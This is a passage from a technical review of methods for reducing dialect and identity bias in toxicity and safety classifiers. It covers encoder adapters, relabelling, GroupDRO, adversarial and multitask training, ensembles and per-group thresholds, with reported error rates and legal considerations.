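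But part of the advantage comes from the design of the experiment. Every debiased encoder was also trained on an extra dataset of labelled abuse, which SentDebias doesn't use, and much of the improvement appeared without the penalty. When the first and second tasks differed more, the benefit disappeared. Jin and colleagues debiased an encoder on occupations and then trained it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.5 after transfer without debiasing and 9.3 after transfer with it. The penalty offset part of the harm from the transfer, but ordinary fine-tuning still gave the smallest gap.

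### Moving dialect towards standard English

Adapters are small trainable modules that a builder inserts between the layers of an encoder whose own weights stay fixed. *TADA* (2023) uses them to make an encoder treat dialect text more like standard text. It starts from standard sentences and changes their grammar and word forms to match a dialect, which produces pairs with the same meaning. It then trains the adapter to bring the two representations of each pair together, for whole sentences and for grammatical features. In its simplest form, such an alignment loss is the squared distance between them:

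loss = ‖f(dialect sentence) − f(standard sentence)‖²

The builder can combine this adapter with one trained on a task in standard English alone. This combination improved results for dialect on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. *DADA* (2023) trains nearly 200 adapters, each for one feature of English dialects, and combines those relevant to a given text. With the full set, performance improved in five dialects.

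In principle, this suits a safety filter better than erasure does, because it moves harmless dialect posts towards harmless standard posts and harmful dialect posts towards harmful standard posts. In case B, it would move harmless dialect posts from (0.8, 2) towards (0, 0), and a head trained only on standard English would then classify them correctly. But the rewriting rules cover grammar and word forms, while Harris and colleagues found that replacing swear words had a large effect on classifiers, with little sign that grammar did. An adapter that handles "he be working" might not help with a friendly use of "ass". GLUE doesn't measure false positives on harmless dialect, so the benefit for safety filters is untested.

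### Learned edits for frozen embeddings

Two papers from October 2026 propose more flexible edits for frozen encoders. Neither tested a safety classifier.

FAIRSPLIT, the method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, divides the embedding into a part that the head may use and a part that it never sees. On top of a frozen encoder, it trains a small network that produces 256 numbers, and it assigns number j according to

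b_j = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

V_class is how much the number varies among examples of the same class, and V_group is how much it varies among members of the same group. If a number is informative about the class, it varies little within each class, so its b_j is high. The head receives the numbers for which b_j exceeds 0.5. A penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence in the paper's theorem, pushes information about the group out of those numbers and into the rest.

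They tested this on celebrity faces with a frozen ViT-L/14 version of CLIP and gender as the protected attribute. They learned the split on recognising high cheekbones, then trained a new linear head to recognise young people without using gender labels. Compared with the same design without the split, the gap between women and men in positive prediction rates fell from 21.4 points to 9.1, and the gap in true positive rates from 4.9 to 0.8. Average precision, a measure of how well the head ranks the pictures, fell from 96.5% to 93.1%.

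Across four tasks on CLIP features, a linear probe predicted gender correctly about 98% of the time from the whole embedding, but only 50% to 64% of the time from the part used by the classification head, where chance is 50%. A small neural network still predicted it correctly from that part 89% to 97% of the time. Recoverable gender information doesn't necessarily make a filter unfair. With a fine-tuned image encoder, even a linear probe recovered gender from the part used by the head 88.2% of the time, although the gender gap in positive predictions had fallen from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points.

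FAIRSPLIT needs group labels during training, which would be a problem for dialect. When the task was to predict which celebrity faces had the label "attractive", wrong gender labels did more harm than missing ones. FAIRSPLIT reduced the gap from 52.8 points to 28.0 when 30% of the gender labels were missing, but the gap was 53.1 when 30% were wrong. The Blodgett model makes dialect errors at least that often on web pages, judging by the native speakers who checked its selections from C4, though it is more accurate on tweets.

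Mertia and colleagues avoid group labels altogether. In their dataset of cars, where background and a nearby object are misleading clues, they noticed that two cars of different types got very similar embeddings mainly when they shared one of the clues. Of all pairs of different types, 18.1% shared at least one, but of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% did. Their method learns a matrix W that pushes such pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar pairs of the same type:

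loss = mean of max(0, s − m₁) over different-type pairs + mean of max(0, m₂ − s) over same-type pairs

Here s is the cosine similarity of a pair after multiplication by W, and the margins m₁ and m₂ determine when the method stops moving a pair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% for a linear head on the unedited embeddings to 81.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 90.6%. On bird species with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.0%.

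The test closest to social bias was classifying faces by age when a demographic attribute was a misleading clue. When 0.5% of the training faces went against the misleading pattern, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 84.0%. When 5% did, the edit raised it from 92.0% to 95.9%. Adding counterexamples to the training data therefore helped more than the edit did, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

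The method's reliance on class labels could be a serious weakness in a safety filter. Suppose annotators have marked a harmless dialect post as harmful. CLIP or BERT may correctly place it very close to similar posts labelled "harmless", but the method would select exactly those pairs and push them apart, treating their similarity as bias because of the annotators' mistake.

### Changing what the encoder learns from

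These methods all repair an encoder after pretraining. *FairDeDup* (Slyman and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier, when developers remove near-duplicates from a web collection to make training cheaper. The usual procedure groups images with similar embeddings and keeps only some of each group, regardless of who is in them. FairDeDup instead favours keeping images of people whom the collection under-represents. CLIP-type encoders trained on the resulting version of LAION-400M scored better on fairness for photographs of people than encoders trained after ordinary deduplication, and were about as accurate on standard tests. The comparison covered the encoders' own classifications, not the errors of a harm filter built on them.

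## Attempts to remove bias in the training data and the head

A builder can also leave the pretrained encoder as it is and change the labelled examples, the training objective or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Changing the examples has worked well in some trials. Kim and colleagues removed nearly all of the disparity by retraining DistilBERT with about eight prompts per dialect. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis found that swapping group words in the examples reduced bias more than debiasing the encoder did. But new examples don't correct wrong labels, and annotators seem to have judged many harmless AAE tweets too harshly.

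### Training around biased labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a fairer classifier on such labels without changing them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Founta collection, merging "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class.

One approach was debiased training. A weak classifier sees only the suspect features, such as counts of swear words or the estimated probability of AAE. During training, the system combines the weak classifier's probabilities (b) with RoBERTa's (p):

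combined prediction = softmax(log p + g log b)

For each tweet, the system learns a value, g, that sets how much the weak classifier counts. RoBERTa gains little by repeating the weak classifier's predictions, so it should learn to rely on other evidence. The builder then discards the weak classifier.

The other approach was to filter the training data. AFLite drops tweets that simple linear classifiers get right, on the theory that these tweets are easy because of a shortcut. DataMaps sorts tweets into "easy", "ambiguous" and "hard" by how confidently a model predicts their labels during training. Each filtered set kept a third of the tweets. The last three columns of the table show false positive rates on tweets with identity terms, tweets with swear words and tweets in AAE.

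| Training | F1 | Identity terms | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Debiased for swear words | 85.6 | 14.0% | 43.7% | – |
| Debiased for all listed words | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
| Debiased for dialect | 92.3 | – | – | 16.1% |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.5 | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
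| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |

Debiased training cut false positives on swear words by about 20 points, but the F1 scores for tweets with swear words imply that the classifier debiased for those words missed roughly a fifth of the ones that annotators had called toxic, while the ordinary classifier missed at most about 5%. Some of the missed tweets may have been mislabeled as toxic. Debiasing for dialect hardly changed anything.

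Training on the hard tweets did better, lowering false positives for identity terms and AAE without lowering F1. Swear words and identity terms are more strongly associated with toxic labels in the easy tweets than in the full data, yet the classifier trained on the easy tweets had fewer false positives for both. Such associations in a training set therefore don't reliably predict how a classifier will behave.

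### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues then changed some of the labels. They reasoned that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. This follows the experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who knew a tweet's dialect found it less offensive. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to translate the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

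The classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 16.8% with the original labels, and its F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6. No other method in the comparison reduced the AAE rate as much. Both classifiers used the same pretrained RoBERTa, so the improvement must come from the labels. The fall in F1 is hard to interpret because the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels, so disagreeing with a wrong label lowers a classifier's score.

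The classifiers were also tested on 12,000 tweets without toxicity labels, from users who had stated their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of African American users' tweets and 7.2% of white users' tweets, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Training on the hard tweets had succeeded on African American English, but here it left the gap at 5.3 points. Relabelling reduced it to 3.7. African Americans made up about 9% of the survey's participants. If they also wrote about 9% of these tweets, the classifier trained on relabelled data flagged only about 22 fewer of their tweets than the ordinary one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

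The new labels are synthetic, and the researchers strongly caution against using the method in a real filter. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and the model could add toxic language when it translates. It also sometimes replaced profanity with milder words, which may have made a tweet look harmless for reasons unrelated to dialect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the label changes and agreed with 84% on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong. The researchers recommend using translations written by people and annotators who speak AAE, which would cost more but avoid these problems.

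### Giving some groups more weight

When the labels are sound but some groups are rare, a builder can change how much each example counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an example. Reweighting counts each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that every group has the same total weight. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g is the average loss in group g, n_g the number of its examples, n the total number of examples and G the number of groups, the three objectives are

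ordinary = Σ (n_g / n) L_g

reweighted = (1/G) Σ L_g

GroupDRO = max over g of L_g

Suppose that 90% of the harmless posts are in standard English, with an average loss of 0.1, and 10% are in dialect, with an average loss of 0.9. The ordinary objective is 0.18, which looks acceptable. The reweighted objective is 0.5, and the GroupDRO objective is 0.9.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made GroupDRO practical for large networks. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it as training proceeds:

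q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g), then rescale the weights to add up to 1

Groups with high losses gain weight, and η sets how quickly. A group usually combines an attribute with a label, such as "harmless and in dialect". The builder needs to know the group of every training example, but the finished classifier runs without that information.

GroupDRO can fail in large networks because a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing for the method to correct. In a test on celebrity photographs, where gender was a misleading clue to hair colour, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with either ordinary training or GroupDRO. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with GroupDRO. On a language task with BERT, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while reweighting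 lowered it to 64.8%.

The gains on toxic comments are smaller. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for classifiers whose data change after training, includes DistilBERT trained on Civil Comments. With ordinary training, accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% in the worst group. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Balancing toxic and harmless comments, with no information about groups, raised it to 69.2%, so most of the benefit apparently came from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments.

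*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) shows how the extra weight affects scores. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT with each objective on 160,000 comments of the same kind and calculated two AUCs for each identity. For comments that mention white people, for example, the first AUC is the chance that a harmless one scores below a toxic comment with no identity terms. The second is the chance that a toxic one scores above a harmless comment with no identity terms.

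| | Ordinary | Reweighted | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mention ranked below toxic background | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Toxic mention ranked above harmless background | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Extra errors on comments mentioning white people | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Harmless mentions scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both methods seem to have made the classifier more lenient towards comments that mention the group, including harmful ones, without making it much better at distinguishing harmful comments from harmless ones. The gap in total errors at a threshold of 0.5 widened slightly. Most harmless comments scored lower after reweighting, but about a tenth now scored above 0.9, so a platform that removes only posts with very high scores would have wrongly removed more harmless comments. Results for other groups varied. For comments mentioning gay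 people, reweighting reduced the gap in errors from 16.5 points to 12.6.

Both methods also depend on correct labels. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found that GroupDRO had a clear advantage on Civil Comments when the labels had no added errors. If annotators have marked many harmless AAE tweets as toxic, the group "toxic and in AAE" may have the highest loss, and GroupDRO would then push the classifier to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

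### Hiding dialect or learning it

The adversarial penalty that Jin and colleagues used to debias an encoder can also be applied while training the filter. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried two versions on the Founta collection. The first, gradient negation, reverses the adversary's training signal when it reaches the encoder. The second alternates between training the adversary to recognise dialect and training the encoder to make the adversary's output 0.5, an even guess.

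Two samples each contained equal numbers of African American English (AAE) and white-aligned tweets. The first kept each dialect's original mix of labels, in which AAE tweets are labeled abusive much more often. The second gave both dialects the same mix. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly chose a harmful class.

| Mix of labels | Method | AAE: abusive | AAE: hateful | White-aligned: abusive | White-aligned: hateful |
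|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 8.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Original | Alternating | 8.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Original | Gradient negation | 8.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Same for both | None | 10.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Same for both | Alternating | 8.6% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Same for both | Gradient negation | 8.6% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

With the original mix, the penalties barely changed the gap, although the adversary's accuracy at recognising dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most runs. Iftimie and Zinn found that the penalties worked better when both dialects had the same mix. But the classifiers mostly exchanged one error for another on AAE tweets, labelling fewer as abusive and more as hateful. They also flagged more white-aligned tweets, which was the main reason the gap narrowed. When the researchers merged the two harmful classes, as a filter that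 only blocks or allows posts would, the improvement disappeared.

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, did the opposite and trained the encoder to recognise dialect. They put several heads on one DeBERTa encoder. One judges whether a post is offensive, another whether it is in AAE, and the rest judge whether it is intentional, lewd, aimed at a group or written by a member of that group. Training takes the heads in turn, and each one's loss also updates the encoder. With only the first two heads, the encoder in effect minimises

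L_offensive + L_dialect

where adversarial training subtracts the second term. Adding it might help in a situation like case B of the two-coordinate example, where the head needs information about dialect to correct the encoder's bias.

| Heads | AAE: harmless flagged | Other posts: harmless flagged | AAE: offensive caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 91.8% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 93.8% |
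| All five judgements, no dialect | 33.1% | 18.1% | 93.4% |
| All five judgements and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 93.5% |

The dialect head reduced false positives in AAE by 1.8 points without missing more offensive posts. But training on the other four judgements without the dialect head reduced false positives by 4.1 points, and adding the dialect head to that version undid about half of the gain. Training on a more detailed account of what makes a post offensive apparently helped most. The best version still had a gap of 15 points between AAE and other posts.

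These figures also depend on dialect labels from another classifier. In a test with equal numbers of AAE and other tweets, 80% of the tweets it labelled AAE were also labelled AAE in the Blodgett team's corpus. If only 2% of the posts were in AAE, as in the full corpus, that share would be about 7%. The "AAE" group may therefore contain many posts that the classifier mistook for AAE.

### Correcting a classifier from outside

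All of these remedies involve retraining the filter, which a company that rents one can't do. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small model, with on the order of a thousand parameters, on the scores from three existing classifiers. One was Detoxify and the others were proprietary. The small model's input doesn't include the text, so it can correct an error only if the scores differ in a way that reveals it, for example if a post scores high for "sensitive topic" but low for "insult".

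The researchers used a language model to rewrite each training text to refer to other identities. For example, a sentence about a Muslim friend at a mosque might become one about a Hindu friend at a temple. After a first round of training, they resampled the data to include more examples from the groups with the worst scores, and trained again. They measured bias as the variance of the scores within each set of rewritten texts, averaged over all the sets.

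This variance fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, fell by 1.8% for hate on the original test set and rose by 13.9% on the rewritten one. The hate score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request for a threatening letter to a Latino person rose from 0.11 to 0.94, so the remedy doesn't seem to work just by lowering every score. But as with the word swaps of Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, the test set measures consistency under the same kind of rewriting as the training set, and it did not include differences in dialect.

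The study presents the method as an alternative that takes fewer resources than retraining classifiers built on large language models, but it didn't test any of those classifiers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned language models to treat AAE and standard English alike, though for rating people's traits rather than for moderation. The difference between dialects shrank for half of the traits but grew for several others, including intelligence and sophistication. Rewriting a guard model's policy avoids retraining, but it risks the leniency towards derogatory texts that Chance and Chang found in ShieldGemma.

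### A second classifier for AAE

A system can also account for dialect when it classifies a post. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) starts with an ordinary BERT classifier. If it flags a tweet, the Blodgett model estimates the dialect. If the probability of AAE is at least 0.6, a second BERT makes the final decision, so this second model can remove flags but not add them. The researchers trained it further on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then fine-tuned it on only the AAE tweets in the toxicity data.

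| Test data | AAE: harmless flagged, before | After | AAE: harmful missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined, any toxicity | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined, hate only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The first three improvements are very small in absolute terms. Annotators labeled nearly all of the AAE tweets toxic, so only about 17 in the Founta test set and 13 in the Davidson test set were labeled harmless. In each set, the second classifier reduced the number of harmless tweets wrongly flagged as toxic by less than one on average.

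The increase in missed hate is much larger. Halevy and colleagues suggest that more misses in AAE may mean the system has unlearned the annotators' bias, and they judged the original labels wrong for at least 6 of the 17 AAE tweets it misclassified in one run. This explanation is plausible for the broad label "toxic" but less convincing for hate, because Sap and colleagues found little correlation between AAE and the hate labels in either collection. A system that misses four in five hateful tweets in AAE protects the dialect's speakers poorly, whatever its effect on false positives.

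The same review of errors found three toxic tweets that the Blodgett model had misidentified as AAE. Two were abusive towards Black people. The first classifier had flagged both, but the second did not, probably because it had seen few examples of such abuse. The researchers note that a stricter cutoff of 0.8 for AAE would have avoided these mistakes, though it would also have sent fewer real AAE tweets to the second classifier.

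### Separate thresholds

A simpler method is to keep one classifier and flag a post from group g only if its score exceeds that group's threshold, t_g. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags three times as many harmless posts from B as from A, so the operator raises B's threshold to 0.7.

| | A at 0.5 | B at 0.5 | B at 0.7 |
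|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 (5%) | 150 (15%) | 50 (5%) |
| Harmful posts missed | 10 (10%) | 12 (12%) | 30 (30%) |

The false positive rates are now equal, but the gap in false negative rates has grown from 2 points to 20. After the change, the classifier wrongly flags 100 fewer harmless posts but misses 18 more harmful ones. If people in group B mostly write to each other, they will also receive most of the extra abuse. The operator could instead equalise the false positive rates by lowering A's threshold, but that would add errors for A without helping B.

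The trade-off arises because the filter is worse at telling B's harmful posts from its harmless ones. If the filter had scored all of B's posts higher by the same amount, raising B's threshold by that amount would have equalised both error rates. The DistilBERT filter that Kim and colleagues audited roughly fits that pattern for AAE but not for Chicano English. An operator therefore needs both error rates for a group before deciding whether a separate threshold will help.

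Surana gave each group its own threshold on the ordinarily trained classifier, chosen to minimise the gap in total errors between comments mentioning that group and comments with no identity terms. The gap for white people went from 19.9 points to 19.7, and the gap for Muslims widened from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana attributes this to a few harmless comments that score as high as the most toxic ones, so that no threshold can separate them. That explanation fits the reweighted classifier better than this one, which scored only 0.5% of harmless comments about either group above 0.9. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the test set had 247 comments mentioning Muslims and a threshold chosen on a similar number of validation comments could easily work poorly on new ones. Total error is also harder to equalise than the false positive rate, for which separate thresholds nearly always work.

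### Knowing who belongs to a group

The remedies differ in when someone has to identify a group, and in how much control the operator needs over the filter.

| Remedy | Group information needed | Access needed | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Dialect of training posts | Labels and retraining | Yes, tweets by authors of stated race |
| Reweighting, GroupDRO | Group of every training post | Retraining | Not for bias in toxicity filters |
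| Dialect head | Dialect of training posts | Retraining | No |
| Small model on existing scores | Identities mentioned in training texts | Scores only | No |
| Second classifier for AAE | Dialect of every flagged post | Scores and AAE training data | No, new splits of the training collections |
| Separate thresholds | Group of every post | Scores only | No |

With the first four remedies, a builder can identify groups once, have people check the result and then deploy a filter that doesn't identify the writer's group. GroupDRO may tolerate some mistakes in this step, since Sagawa and colleagues found in supplementary experiments that it could still work with imperfectly specified groups. The last two remedies have to identify the group while the filter is running, and no one checks the guess before it affects a decision.

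Detecting an identity that a post mentions may be as easy as finding a word, but detecting the author's identity is much harder. Platforms rarely know a user's race, and many African Americans write most of their posts in standard English, so a system that looks for African American English (AAE) would miss them. It would also apply its rules to people who merely use words common in AAE. If posts in a dialect have a higher threshold for flagging, people who want to post abuse have a reason to imitate that dialect.

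The law can also be an obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. An estimate of whether a user writes in AAE may well count as such data, because it is used as a proxy for race. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races. That rule doesn't cover content moderation, but it shows that separate thresholds can count as discrimination even when they are meant to reduce a disparity. Using group labels only to audit a filter or build its training set carries less legal risk, though the European rules can still apply.
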